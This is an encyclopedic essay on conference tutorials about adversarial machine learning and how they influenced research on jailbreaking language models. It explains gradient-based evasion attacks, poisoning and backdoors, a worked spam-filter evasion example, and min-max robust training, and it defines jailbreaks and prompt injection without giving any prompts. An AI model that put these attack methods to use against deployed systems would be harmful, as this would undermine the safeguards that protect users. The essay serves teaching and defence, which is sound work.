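# Conference tutorials and online notes on adversarial robustness, and their influence on jailbreak research

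## Adversarial examples and the tutorials that teach them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong, often by a change too small for a person to notice. Adversarial machine learning is the study of such attacks and of defences against them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide to the field's terms from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, counts more than 11,354 papers in the field on a single preprint server between 2021 and July 2024.

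Since the mid-2010s, researchers have taught adversarial robustness to newcomers through conference tutorials, slide decks and free online notes. They first used spam filters, malware detectors and image classifiers as examples. By 2024 they were giving similar tutorials on large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

### A classifier, its loss and its gradient

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. An image classifier receives a colour photograph as a list of numbers, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel, so a picture of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 150,528 numbers. The classifier combines these with its parameters, which are adjustable numbers and often far more numerous, and returns a probability for each category, such as "pig" or "airliner".

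Training sets the classifier's parameters using a loss, a number that measures how wrong the classifier is on an example whose right answer is known. The loss is commonly the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the right answer. If the classifier gives "pig" a probability of 91% for a photograph of a pig, the loss is about 0.09; if the probability falls to 1%, the loss is about 4.6. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, that measure how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. The training program repeatedly moves every parameter a small step against its slope, so that the average loss over the training examples falls.

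An attacker can apply the same calculus to the picture. In *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, the notes to a lecture at MIT, Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) contrast training, which changes the parameters to lower the loss, with an attack, which holds the parameters fixed and changes the input to raise it. The gradient with respect to the input has one slope for each of the 150,528 numbers in the photograph. The sign of each slope shows whether a little more or a little less of that colour at that spot raises the loss. The attacker uses the slopes to search for the change that raises the loss most, among those that some rule permits.

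### The pig and the airliner

Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University and Aleksander Mądry of MIT showed a simple picture of such an attack in a tutorial at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. The conference met in Montreal in the first week of December 2018 (Packt Hub, 2018). Near the start, their slides, *Adversarial Robustness*, show a photograph that a classifier labels "pig" with 91% confidence. They then add a pattern of noise multiplied by 0.005, and the classifier labels the result "airliner" with 99% confidence, though a person still sees the same pig. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, a change of 0.005 is little more than one of the 255 steps of brightness in an ordinary image file.

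A note under the noise reads "NOT random". Mądry and colleagues report in the MIT notes that random noise causes a mistake only a small fraction of the time, whereas mistakes are common when the noise follows the gradient. The picture is therefore evidence of what a deliberate search can find, but a poor guide to how often a dirty lens or bad light would make the classifier fail.

Kolter and Mądry also put notes with runnable code online, and their first chapter builds the demonstration step by step. Zhang (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness*, presents the same demonstration with the same pretrained network, ResNet50, which assigns the original photograph a 99.6% probability of being a hog. The code changes each pixel value by at most 2/255 and takes thirty gradient steps to raise the loss on "hog". The network then labels the picture "wombat" with high confidence, although the attack only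 pushed away from the correct label and had no target. A second run of a hundred steps adds a term that favours a category the attacker chooses, and the label becomes "airliner". The attack takes about a dozen lines of code, so a student can repeat it in an afternoon.

Teachers still use the picture. Sharan (2025) showed it in the first lecture of a machine-learning course on 27 August 2025, crediting Kolter and Mądry's notes but giving slightly different confidences, 90% and 99.9%.

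### What the attacker wants, knows and can change

The demonstration is impressive only if the attacker's changes to the photograph are limited, and somebody has to choose the limit. In the main case that Mądry and colleagues treat, no pixel may change by more than a budget ε (epsilon). They also mention small rotations and shifts, and advise choosing the permitted changes to suit the problem. These changes make up the perturbation set, which is one part of a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change.

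Vassilev and colleagues classify attackers' goals as ordinary computer security does. An attacker may want to put a system out of service, make it give wrong answers, as in the pig example, or extract private information about its training data or design. They also list six capabilities an attacker may have, including control over the training data, the model's parameters, or the inputs to a finished model, and the ability to send queries and read the replies.

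Attacks are classified by how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model and can compute the gradient directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the outputs, as a customer of an online service does. Gray-box attacks fall in between. The attacker may, for example, know how a network is laid out but not the values of its parameters. Vassilev and colleagues concede that white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions but defend them as a test against the worst case. They consider black-box attacks the most practical. Mądry and Kolter argue that limiting access does not make a model secure, because an attacker with enough queries can copy the model or build adversarial examples from its replies.

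Two families of attack differ in timing. Evasion alters inputs to a finished model. The pig is an example, though the term "evasion" suits attacks on detectors better. IAPR's *Adversarial Pattern Recognition*, the outline of a 2016 tutorial, gives the example of malware whose author rewrites the code until a detector passes it as legitimate. Poisoning alters the training data. An attacker who controls even a small fraction of the examples may be able to make the model err more often later. The attacker needs access to the data, and some systems make this easier by retraining on whatever they collect in use. The same outline names PDFRate, an online tool for detecting malware in PDF files, as one that updated its model from users' feedback.

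### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Language models brought new terms, including "jailbreak" and "prompt injection". A large language model writes text in reply to text, and its developers usually train it to refuse some requests, such as those for help with serious harm. A jailbreak is an input that makes the model produce what its developers trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and these divert the model from its user's task. The person typing is usually the victim of a prompt injection, whereas in a jailbreak that person is the attacker.

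The terms "prompt injection" and "jailbreak" vary in usage. Vassilev and colleagues apply "prompt injection" to any attack that exploits the mixing of untrusted text with instructions from a more trusted party, such as the designer of an application. This includes "direct" injection, where a user types instructions to override the designer's, and "indirect" injection, where the instructions are hidden in a web page. The abstract of the 2025 ICML tutorial *Jailbreaking LLMs and Agentic Systems* extends "jailbreak" from harmful text to software agents that violate a user's privacy and robots that do physical harm under a language model's control.

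A jailbreak, like the pig image, is an input crafted to make a trained model fail. Vassilev and colleagues define an adversarial example as a modified input that causes "misclassification or misbehavior", which seems broad enough to cover both. Yet they give predictive and generative systems separate taxonomies, and the two cases do differ. A jailbreak need not resemble any original input, so a limit of 2/255 per pixel has no obvious counterpart. There is also no single correct label to compare with the reply, so a person, a rule or another model has to judge whether the attack succeeded.

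### What a conference tutorial is

Large machine-learning conferences set aside time, often a whole day, for tutorials, which are sessions of a few hours where specialists teach an area to people who do not work in it. Vernade and White (2026), the tutorial chairs of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), explain the purpose of these sessions in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Tutorials*. They want graduate students to learn a topic in depth from experts, and practitioners and theorists to learn the foundations along with the "dark-arts" of making methods work.

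The format hardly changes between conferences. ICML (2025) asked for two hours with one or two presenters, and ICML (2026) for two and a half hours. NeurIPS's *Call for Tutorials 2026* (2026) also sets two and a half hours and allows three speakers, who must leave time for the background that a doctoral student from another area would need. It encourages them to share code, slides or exercises as well. These materials add a good deal to a tutorial's influence, since a few hundred people may hear the talk but anyone can read the notes for years afterwards.

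Vernade and White give an unusually full account of how they chose the tutorials. They first confirmed three invited tutorials. Then they collected 118 suggestions from the research community, condensed these into six topics and called for proposals. Both chairs read all 52 proposals and accepted seven, judging them on quality, the presenters' expertise in the topic and their teaching experience.

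One of the six topics was safety, grouped with watermarking and "machine unlearning", which means removing the influence of particular data from a trained model. Of the ten tutorials on the final programme, one has unlearning in its title and none mentions attacks or jailbreaks. The main programme in July 2026 did include a session on jailbreak research, ICML's *Oral 3F AI Safety & Jailbreaks*. It opened with a talk on a system that turns published jailbreak papers into runnable code so that researchers can compare attacks under the same rules.

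Because tutorial presenters are chosen for their expertise, they are largely the people who built the area, and they are likely to teach their own methods. To counter this, NeurIPS asks presenters to cover more than their own results and gives priority to people who have not presented a tutorial there or at ICML in the past five years. These are the rules for 2025 and 2026, and the committees of 2016 or 2018 may have worked differently.

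### What the tutorials taught, and whether it mattered

Organisers of tutorials on adversarial examples described their subject differently. Biggio and Roli, in *Wild patterns*, addressed the security community and began from an intelligent attacker who adapts. Kolter and Mądry, in the abstract of their NeurIPS tutorial *Adversarial Robustness*, promised to go beyond security and asked whether machine learning can be reliable where "most of the time" is not good enough. Both tutorials follow roughly the same order, which can be called "attack-then-defend framing". They fix a threat model, build attacks within it, then build defences and measure them against those attacks.

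Some evidence suggests that this teaching shaped research on jailbreaks. In 2018, Mądry and Kolter listed "ML Alignment", the problem of making systems do what people intend, after security and safety among their reasons to care about brittle models. The speakers therefore saw some connection, though two words on a slide are weak evidence. A 2024 course at the University of Pennsylvania is more suggestive. Its lecture on adversarial examples credits Kolter and Mądry's tutorial, and its schedule puts defences on 7 February and a guest lecture on language models on 12 February. Robey's *Robustness in the age of LLMs*, the slides for a lecture to Penn's course on trustworthy machine learning, starts with adversarial machine learning and then covers jailbreak attacks, defences and leaderboards.

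A syllabus like this shows that the teachers regarded jailbreaks as a continuation of the older subject. It is still unclear whether a tutorial led anyone to design an attack or a test of one, because researchers could have picked up the same habits from the papers that the tutorials summarise. Better evidence would be, for example, a jailbreak paper that takes its algorithm or evaluation rules from the teaching material, or a researcher who came to jailbreaks through such a course.

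The main cases, by date:

- **2016:** *Adversarial Pattern Recognition*, at the International Conference on Pattern Recognition, with spam, malware and biometric identification as its applications.
- **2018:** Biggio and Roli's half-day *Wild patterns*.
- **December 2018:** Kolter and Mądry's tutorial at NeurIPS, with its companion notes.
- **February 2024:** Robey's guest lecture at Penn.
- **2024:** two tutorials on attacks against language models at computational-linguistics conferences, one at NAACL and one at ACL, *Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2024).
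- **July 2025:** Hassani, Karbasi and Robey (2025), in *Jailbreaking LLMs and Agentic Systems*, at ICML, and ACL's *Guardrails and Security for LLMs* (2025), an afternoon session in Vienna.
- **2025 and 2026:** teaching at Harvard and then at Cagliari that treats image attacks and jailbreaks as one subject.

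## Biggio and Roli's tutorials: modelling the attacker as in computer security

Battista Biggio and Fabio Roli of the University of Cagliari in Italy came to adversarial examples through work on spam filters and malware detectors, which attackers are always trying to evade. Their tutorials describe the attacker first, as a security engineer would, and derive the attacks from that description.

### From the 2016 tutorial to the 2025 keynote

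The 2016 outline, IAPR's *Adversarial Pattern Recognition*, was meant to teach students the whole design cycle of a classifier that faces an opponent, including how to measure and reduce its weaknesses. It does not mention deep learning, whereas the abstract of Biggio and Roli's half-day *Wild patterns* opens by mentioning deep neural networks.

Biggio's slides for a winter school in Trieste in November 2018, adapted from that tutorial, show how much material had been added within two years. They cover image classifiers, speech recognition, a humanoid robot, and eyeglass frames that made a face-recognition network identify a man as the actress Milla Jovovich. The lecture was still organised around the design cycle, and Roli was teaching much the same cycle in 2023, judging by the course outline in IRDTA's *DeepLearn 2023 Winter*. Biggio, meanwhile, had begun to worry about whether the measurements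 could be trusted. In *Machine Learning Security*, a talk to an ICML workshop in 2022, he listed the lack of a systematic and scalable way to evaluate models among the main things holding the field back.

Biggio's keynote at RAID, a computer-security conference, on 20 October 2025 changed "ten years" in the title to "twenty years". It added a long middle part on robustness tests that had gone wrong, attacks on detectors of Windows malware and phishing pages, and a final part on language models. It dropped the story of the arms race with spammers, the robot, most of the mathematics of poisoning and a long discussion of whether adversarial objects in the physical world are a real threat. Lack of time may explain many of these cuts, since a keynote is much shorter than a half-day tutorial. Both the 2018 and 2025 versions include a toy spam filter, a detector of malicious PDF files and a pair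 of handwritten digits.

### Goal, knowledge and capability

In their 2018 survey, also called *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli describe an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability.

The designer describes the attacker's goal by first choosing among three kinds of harm taken from computer security. An integrity violation gets something past the system while it keeps working normally for everyone else, an availability violation disrupts the system for its legitimate users, and a privacy violation extracts private information. The designer then asks whether the attacker cares about particular inputs or any input, and whether the attacker needs a particular mistake or any mistake. In the pig demonstration, the run that ended in "wombat" was error-generic, because any wrong label would have served, and the run that ended in "airliner" was error-specific. Many papers call error-specific attacks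 "targeted", but Biggio and Roli avoid the term because older security taxonomies already used it for attacks on particular inputs or users.

They write the attacker's knowledge as a list of four items:

θ = (D, X, f, w)

Here D is the training data, X the set of features the classifier uses, f the learning algorithm and w the trained parameters. A white-box attacker knows all four. A gray-box attacker typically knows X and f but not D or w. Such an attacker can collect similar data, perhaps label it by querying the target classifier, and train a surrogate, or stand-in, to attack instead. Attacks built on a surrogate often work on the target too. Biggio and Roli mark each estimated item with a hat, so the gray-box attacker has (D̂, X, f, ŵ) and the black-box attacker has (D̂, X̂, f̂, ŵ).

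Some researchers had described black-box attacks as needing no substantial knowledge, which Biggio and Roli think is overstated. If a malware detector runs each program and records its behaviour, for example, an attacker gains nothing by padding the program with code that never executes. The attacker has to know at least roughly what kind of features the system uses. Attackers also know something about the training data, since anyone attacking an animal classifier knows that it was trained on animals.

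Capability covers which data the attacker can change and how much. Which data they can change separates poisoning, which alters training data, from evasion, which alters only test data. The limits on how much they can change depend on the application. A spam message has to stay readable. Malware has to keep working, so the attacker may be able to add instructions but not remove them, and the corresponding feature counts can only increase. Biggio and Roli write Φ(D_c) for the set of everything the attacker could turn the starting samples D_c into, a more general form of the perturbation set.

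With all this fixed, the best attack is the solution of an optimisation problem:

D_c* ∈ arg max A(D_c′, θ), over all D_c′ in Φ(D_c)

A is a score for how well the manipulated samples D_c′ serve the attacker's goal. For error-generic evasion, A is the classifier's highest score for any wrong class minus its score for the right one, and the distance between the original input x and the altered input x′ is usually limited to d(x, x′) ≤ d_max. For poisoning meant to cause as many errors as possible, A is the loss on clean data of the classifier trained on the poisoned data. Every candidate poison changes the trained classifier, so the attacker's optimisation has the classifier's training nested inside it, and poisoning takes far more computation than evasion.

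### The grid of attacks and the NIST taxonomy

The table pairs each of the three kinds of harm with each of the two kinds of data. It follows Biggio's 2018 slides, and italics mark the entries he had added by 2025.

| | Integrity | Availability | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Test data** | Evasion (adversarial examples) | *Sponge attacks* | Model extraction, model inversion, membership inference |
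| **Training data** | Poisoning that allows later intrusions, such as backdoors | Poisoning that maximises errors, *sponge poisoning* | *Poisoning that makes the model leak private data later* |

A backdoor is a hidden trigger that the attacker plants through mislabelled training examples. If the training data includes stop signs with a sticker and the label "speed limit", the finished model misreads any sign that carries the sticker. Model extraction copies a model from its replies, model inversion reconstructs sensitive data such as a user's face, and membership inference reveals whether a given record was in the training data. Sponge attacks send inputs that increase a model's running time or energy use.

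Two of the grid's six cells were empty in 2018, and both had entries by 2025. A student looking at the grid in 2018 could have asked what an availability attack on test data would look like, which is a good reason to teach the subject this way. But none of this shows that the grid led anyone to the new attacks.

The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues at the US standards institute NIST has mostly the same axes as Biggio and Roli's. It classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For predictive systems, the three goals are the same. NIST makes the stage a separate axis, while Biggio and Roli treat it as part of capability. NIST also lists more capabilities, with separate entries for control of the model's parameters, its source code and the labels on training data. Some of these matter most when several parties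 build a model together or a company buys one from a supplier.

Generative systems fit Biggio's grid less neatly. Vassilev and colleagues add a fourth goal, misuse, for attacks that get around a developer's protections against harmful use, and they list "prompt injection", in their broad sense, under all four goals. A jailbreak would presumably go beside evasion in Biggio's grid, since the attacker alters an input to a finished model. That describes the method well enough, but the attacker may use the output to harm someone outside the system, and none of the three original columns was made for that. The 2025 version still has only those three columns.

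### The arms race with spammers

Around 2005, spammers began to put their messages inside attached images, where text-only filters could not read them. In the 2018 slides, Biggio describes what followed, including his own laboratory's part in it. The Cagliari group built a tool that read the text in the images with optical character recognition and released it as a plug-in for SpamAssassin, a widely used filter. It worked well until spammers covered the images with the kind of visual clutter found in CAPTCHAs, the distorted words on websites that people can read but programs can't. The group responded with a second plug-in that looked for signs of the clutter.

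Biggio and Roli call this a reactive arms race, in which the designer studies each new attack after it appears and then builds a countermeasure. The first users to face a new attack therefore have no protection. In the proactive version, the designer models the attacker before releasing the system, simulates the attack, measures the damage, adds a defence if the damage justifies one, and repeats the process.

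Biggio and Roli turn this into three rules for the designer: know your adversary, be proactive, and protect yourself. Knowing the adversary means specifying its goal, knowledge and capability, and being proactive means solving the optimisation problem that follows. For protection, the designer can train the classifier against the worst allowed changes, which is called robust optimisation, or reject inputs that look unlike the training data. The designer can also take reactive measures, such as retraining often and running decoy services that collect new spam and malware. Biggio and Roli think these can sometimes work better than purely proactive measures.

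Biggio and Roli are wary of defences that depend on secrecy. Their 2018 slides cite Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 principle that a system's security should not rest on unrealistic hopes of keeping things secret. But a nearby slide warns that analysing an all-powerful attacker reveals little about how a system will fare against realistic ones. Both points are reasons to test a system against attackers with several levels of knowledge and capability.

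Biggio and Roli say the proactive cycle is limited because a designer can simulate only attacks that somebody has thought of. They call the rest "unknown unknowns", borrowing Donald Rumsfeld's phrase, and Biggio still listed them as an open problem in the 2025 keynote.

### A spam filter and its security evaluation curve

A linear spam filter gives each word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a message and flags the message if the total passes a threshold. In one of Biggio's examples, the filter flags any total above zero and has these weights:

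- start: +2
- bang, portfolio, winner and year: +1 each
- university: −3
- campus: −4

A message with the first five words scores 6, so the filter flags it. The spammer writes "St4rt" and "b4ng", which the filter doesn't recognise, and adds the word "campus". The score falls to 3 − 4 = −1, and the message gets through.

That takes three changes, but two would have been enough. Adding "campus" and "university" lowers the score by 7, again to −1. When the number of changed words is limited, the best attack on a linear filter starts with the words that have the largest absolute weights. The attack on the slide works, but it makes the filter look slightly safer than it is.

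A security evaluation curve plots a classifier's performance against the strength of the attack. To draw one for this filter, suppose that there are five spam messages. One contains all five of the suspicious words, and each of the others drops one more from the end of the list, until the last contains only "start". Their scores are 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2. Changing a word costs the spammer one unit, whether by misspelling it or adding it. Now compare a second filter with even weights, +1 for each suspicious word and −1 for "university" and "campus", which flags scores of 2 or more. Assume that both raise equally few false alarms on honest mail. If the spammer always makes the best changes available, the share of spam that each filter catches is:

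| Words changed per message | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven weights | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Even weights | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% | 0% |

The uneven filter is better when there is no attack, but changing one word makes it worse than the other filter, because its judgement depends so heavily on "campus". Which filter to prefer depends on how many words a spammer can change before the advertisement stops selling anything, and accuracy on ordinary test data doesn't measure that. Before 2010, researchers had proposed spreading the weights more evenly, on the intuition that the spammer would then have to change more words. The Cagliari group later developed the idea more rigorously for Android malware, with a training method that penalises the largest weight.

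Real curves need more data and a fixed rate of false alarms. For the Android work, the group used 5,600 malicious and 121,000 harmless apps, held false alarms at 1%, and plotted the detection rate against the number of features the attacker could change. Curves can also show that a defence works only within a narrow range of perturbation sizes. Biggio and Roli describe a test on the vision system of iCub, a humanoid robot, which had to recognise 28 objects. A version that rejected inputs far from its training data resisted small changes, but made some extra mistakes when nobody was attacking. With larger changes, the network's internal features no longer distinguished the altered images from genuine examples of the wrong class, and the defence stopped helping, which a test at one small perturbation size would have missed.

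In 2018 Biggio and Roli wrote that these curves assure the designer that performance will not drop by more than δ while the perturbation stays within ε. This holds for the toy filter, where the best attack is easy to find. For a deep network, the attacker's search may miss the best attack, and the curve then shows only how well that particular attack did. Biggio corrected the claim in the 2025 keynote, saying that a failed attack doesn't prove that no adversarial example exists, so measured robustness is an upper bound on true robustness.

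### Whether the field began in 2014

Biggio and Roli trace adversarial machine learning to 2004, ten years before Christian Szegedy and colleagues published their discovery that tiny changes to an image could fool deep networks. Many accounts start the subject in 2014 with that discovery, a date Biggio and Roli call the field's primary misconception. In 2004, Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues showed that a few well-chosen changes to spam could trick a linear filter. They also proposed a defence similar to adversarial training, which repeatedly retrained the filter on simulated attacks. Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek published more work on spam in 2005. In 2006, Marco Barreno and colleagues sorted attacks into those at training time and those at test time, in a paper on whether machine learning could be secure.

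The Cagliari group's own claim rests on a 2013 paper. Earlier that year, Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov had presented a detector of malicious PDF files. Their most aggressive evasion strategy succeeded about half the time against a linear version of the detector, but for only 0.025% of malicious files against a nonlinear one. They said they had no rigorous explanation, but guessed that the nonlinear transformation was too hard for an attacker to invert. Biggio and colleagues, including Šrndić and Laskov, realized that an attacker did not need to invert it, because the gradient of the classifier's score shows which way to change each feature. They ran gradient descent on the score, limiting the total change, and evaded both nonlinear classifiers and neural networks. The attack also worked with limited knowledge of the target, using a surrogate trained on 100 samples instead of the target's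 500. In 2014, Šrndić and Laskov used the same method to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable after all.

There is strong evidence that research on the subject began well before 2014, including workshops dating back to at least 2007 and the papers on spam. The group's narrower claim to have been first with gradient-based attacks is less certain. On a slide from a 2018 lecture, Biggio dated the group's adversarial examples to a year before attacks on deep networks, but in the same lecture he noted that Szegedy's paper was already online as a preprint in 2013. It seems fairer to say that the two discoveries were independent and months apart, and Biggio and Roli call the discovery parallel.

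The dispute is about more than credit, because the two groups asked different questions. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that altered the label, because they wanted to understand what networks had learned, while the Cagliari group wanted to know how badly a detector could fail and so looked for the change, within a limit, that made it most confidently wrong. Biggio and Roli argue that minimal changes are useful for studying a model's sensitivity but are the wrong test of its security, because an attacker who can make a larger change will do so. In the second part of the 2018 slides, Biggio asks whether an attacker needs a minimal perturbation, and points to security applications where it doesn't matter if the altered input looks odd. A student who learned the subject this way would be less surprised by jailbreaks.

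### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Biggio and Roli justify their model of the attacker by appeal to computer security, but Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) say in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that attackers in computer security mostly don't behave this way. The paper's six authors include people from Meta, Norton and the security company Robust Intelligence. One of them, Hyrum Anderson, also helped write the taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

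For evidence, Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradients. They also obtained data from a security company's phishing detector, which could not confidently classify some 9,000 web pages in July 2022 alone. They reported in a talk the following February that the vast majority of these pages were unlike anything in the training data, and that a small subset of the rest used decades-old tricks. They also looked at a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

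The phishing data consists of pages that left the detector uncertain, but the attack that Biggio and Roli teach is designed to produce a confident wrong answer. A successful attack would therefore have passed as legitimate and been missing from the data. Absence from an incident database is also weak evidence, since victims may not notice a good evasion. Apruzzese and colleagues address whether real attackers compute gradients and acknowledge that they "cannot prove it (yet)".

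Apruzzese and colleagues also object, in a complaint that is harder to answer, that the scheme of goal, knowledge, capability and strategy describes an attack on a model, when a model is one component of a larger system. At Facebook, a spammer has to get through several layers of filters, each of which combines machine learning with other techniques. The outer layers exist to stop bulk attacks such as floods of queries, few events reach the deep networks in the last layer, and the spammer may get no immediate or clear sign of what happened. Cost also matters, because attackers choose the cheapest method that works and defenders spend on the most likely threats. Yet of the 88 papers on attacks and defences that the group reviewed, from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only three gave any cost in dollars and none counted human effort.

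Surveys suggest that practitioners mostly agree. Apruzzese and colleagues cite interviews at 28 companies in 2020, where most participants did not know how to respond to questions about attacks on machine learning, and a 2022 survey in which the general response to countermeasures was "Why do so?" Such replies may reflect ignorance as much as judgement. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 practitioners more specific questions, matching the six most-studied attacks to the way people use AI at work. They found that all the existing threat models apply somewhere, but that research often assumes access that attackers seldom have in practice. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same complaint about research on network intrusion detectors, which outsiders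 can't normally query.

Biggio and Roli had discussed a version of the objection years earlier. Biggio's 2018 slides include the question "Are Adversarial Examples a Real Security Threat?" Following Justin Gilmer and colleagues, he also asked when an attacker would do better to attack something other than the model. He answered that such attacks can work in the physical world, but that nobody had yet tested them at scale in realistic conditions.

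Biggio and Roli's use of gradients implies a better reply. In the proactive cycle, the designer computes them to learn how bad an attack could be. The same model of goal, knowledge and capability also covers a spammer who guesses at innocent words without any calculus. The PDF detector shows both the value of this approach and its limits. Testing by guesswork gave an evasion rate of 0.025%, which was badly misleading about what a determined attacker could do. It may still have been a fair forecast for an attacker who only guesses, and if all attackers are like that, a company could reasonably spend its money elsewhere. The disagreement is therefore about how long simple attacks will be good enough for attackers, and how much harm would follow from being wrong about that.

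Attackers can also search systematically without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) uses greedy coordinate gradient, an attack that researchers had developed to jailbreak language models. The paper argues that an attacker without gradients could run much the same search by trying random changes and keeping the best. The Cagliari group had already built a gradient-free attack, which evolves additions to a malicious program by trial and selection. Biggio reported in the keynote that it also got past some commercial antivirus products, which surprised the group.

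By 2025 Biggio had moved somewhat closer to the critics' view. In the keynote's closing slides, he admits that adversarial attacks seemed a toy or academic issue at first, that securing models in isolation is hard, and that the field needs work on whole systems. He describes the older research as toy problems with a clear mathematical formulation, on which researchers have still made little progress after twenty years. He argues that attacks on language models are more realistic, but that security is even harder to evaluate because nobody has clearly defined a secure model.

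## Kolter and Madry's 2018 tutorial: robustness as a min-max problem

Kolter and Mądry start from the loss that ordinary training minimises, whereas Biggio and Roli start from an attacker and work out what that attacker would do. Kolter and Mądry replace the loss on each example with the highest loss that an allowed perturbation can cause. This gives a single min-max formula in which the inner maximisation is the attack and the outer minimisation is the defence, and much of their tutorial is about how to solve it.

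### The session in Montreal

Kolter and Mądry divided their December 2018 session into four parts. Mądry opened with the motivation and the min-max formula. Kolter taught the two technical parts, the first on finding adversarial examples or proving that none exist, and the second on training models to resist them. Mądry ended with how robustness can require more data and lower accuracy, and with its benefits beyond security.

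The slides by Mądry and Kolter open with the falling error rate on ImageNet, a well-known test of photograph recognition. Mądry objected that such results measure errors on data like the training data, while a system in use meets different data. He gave three reasons to worry about this. The first was security, for which he showed eyeglass frames that fool face recognition and voice commands that devices can understand but people can't. The second was safety, for which he showed two videos. The third was alignment, for which he gave no example and said only that researchers need to understand how machine learning fails.

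He then gave "three commandments" for secure and safe machine learning:

- Do not train on data you don't fully trust, because of poisoning.
- Do not let anyone use your model or see its outputs unless you trust them completely, because of model stealing and black-box attacks.
- Do not fully trust your model's predictions, because of adversarial examples.

No company that sells predictions could follow the rule about users, and the slides show two such services, from Google and Microsoft. The rule about data is almost as hard to follow because, according to the slides, deep learning needs so much data that developers can't be too picky about its source. So the commandments are more useful as a list of what can go wrong than as advice. Mądry's own advice was to rethink how machine learning is done and to treat attacks as a stress test. The technical parts of the tutorial are almost entirely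 about adversarial examples.

### From the average loss to the worst loss

Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that make the average loss small:

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of loss(θ, x, y)

Here x is an input, such as a photograph, and y is its correct label. A model can do very well by this measure and still classify the altered pig as an airliner, because the harmful changes are so rare among all possible small changes that they barely affect the average. Mądry called adversarial noise a "needle in a haystack". He argued that ordinary training had not malfunctioned, since its goal had never included robustness.

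To include it, Kolter and Mądry replace the loss on each example with the largest loss that any permitted change δ can cause:

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ maximum over δ in Δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Δ is the perturbation set. The inner maximisation, in brackets, is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimisation is the defender's. Suppose one classifier has an average loss of 0.05 on ordinary pictures and 4 under the worst permitted changes, while another has 0.2 and 0.5. The first classifier is better under the old formula, and the second is better under the new one.

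The min-max idea is much older than deep learning. In *Adversarial attacks and provable defenses*, a lecture to graduate students that spring, Kolter (2018) traces it to robust optimisation, a field that began in the 1970s. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used it to study the robustness of neural networks in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Biggio and Roli's evasion problem is also close to the inner maximisation, but with a different score for the attacker. The tutorial adds a way to organise the whole subject. Its notes describe every attack and defence as an approximate way to solve the inner problem, the outer problem or both.

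### Why the attacker moves second

The maximum is inside the minimum, so the defender chooses θ first and the attacker then chooses δ. The fourth chapter of the notes, *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, explains that the attacker therefore knows all the parameters and can choose a different δ for each input. This amounts to a white-box attack, so the formulation follows Kerckhoffs's principle, which Biggio and Roli cite.

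The order matters. Suppose a spammer can use one of two tricks, and a defender can install one of two spam filters, each of which stops a different trick. If the spammer commits first, the defender installs the matching filter and stops all the spam. If the defender commits first, the spammer uses the trick that filter misses, and all the spam gets through. Moving second is never a disadvantage in such a game, so a model that does well by the min-max formula should also do well against an attacker who knows less.

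Confusion over whether the attacker or the defender moves first had already wasted some effort. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that an attack procedure that ignores the defender's model produces a fixed distribution of inputs, which the defender can sample and train on. Several groups had proposed detectors that recognised adversarial examples by their statistical traces, which works well if the attacker goes first. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner then broke many of these detectors. Gilmer and colleagues think clearer rules in each paper might have avoided this cycle.

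Kolter and Madry acknowledge that the assumption may be too strong. Perhaps no real attacker could find the exact worst-case change to a large model's input, but it is hard to define an attacker's "power" precisely enough to rely on that.

To train on the new formula, the defender needs the gradient of the worst-case loss with respect to θ. Danskin's theorem allows the defender to find the worst δ, hold it fixed and compute the ordinary gradient there. The theorem requires the exact maximum, which is usually impossible to find for a neural network. In their MIT lecture notes, Mądry and colleagues add that the theorem doesn't directly apply to deep networks because they are not convex. In practice, the method works better the closer the attack comes to the true maximum, so it makes sense to study the inner problem first.

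### The linear case

For a linear classifier, the inner problem has an exact solution that takes only a few lines to derive. The classifier computes w·x + b, where w is a list of weights, and uses the sign to choose between two classes. The correct class, y, is either +1 or −1, so the margin, y(w·x + b), is positive when the classifier is right. The loss is log(1 + e^(−margin)), which falls as the margin rises, so an attacker maximizes the loss by minimizing the margin.

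Adding δ to the input changes the margin by

y(w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + …)

Suppose that each δᵢ can be anything between −ε and ε. The choice of one δᵢ has no effect on the other terms, so the attacker can minimise the terms one at a time. The best choice is δᵢ = −yε·sign(wᵢ), which makes each term −ε|wᵢ|. The worst-case margin is therefore

y(w·x + b) − ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

The margin falls by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Kolter proves this as a lemma in his spring lecture.

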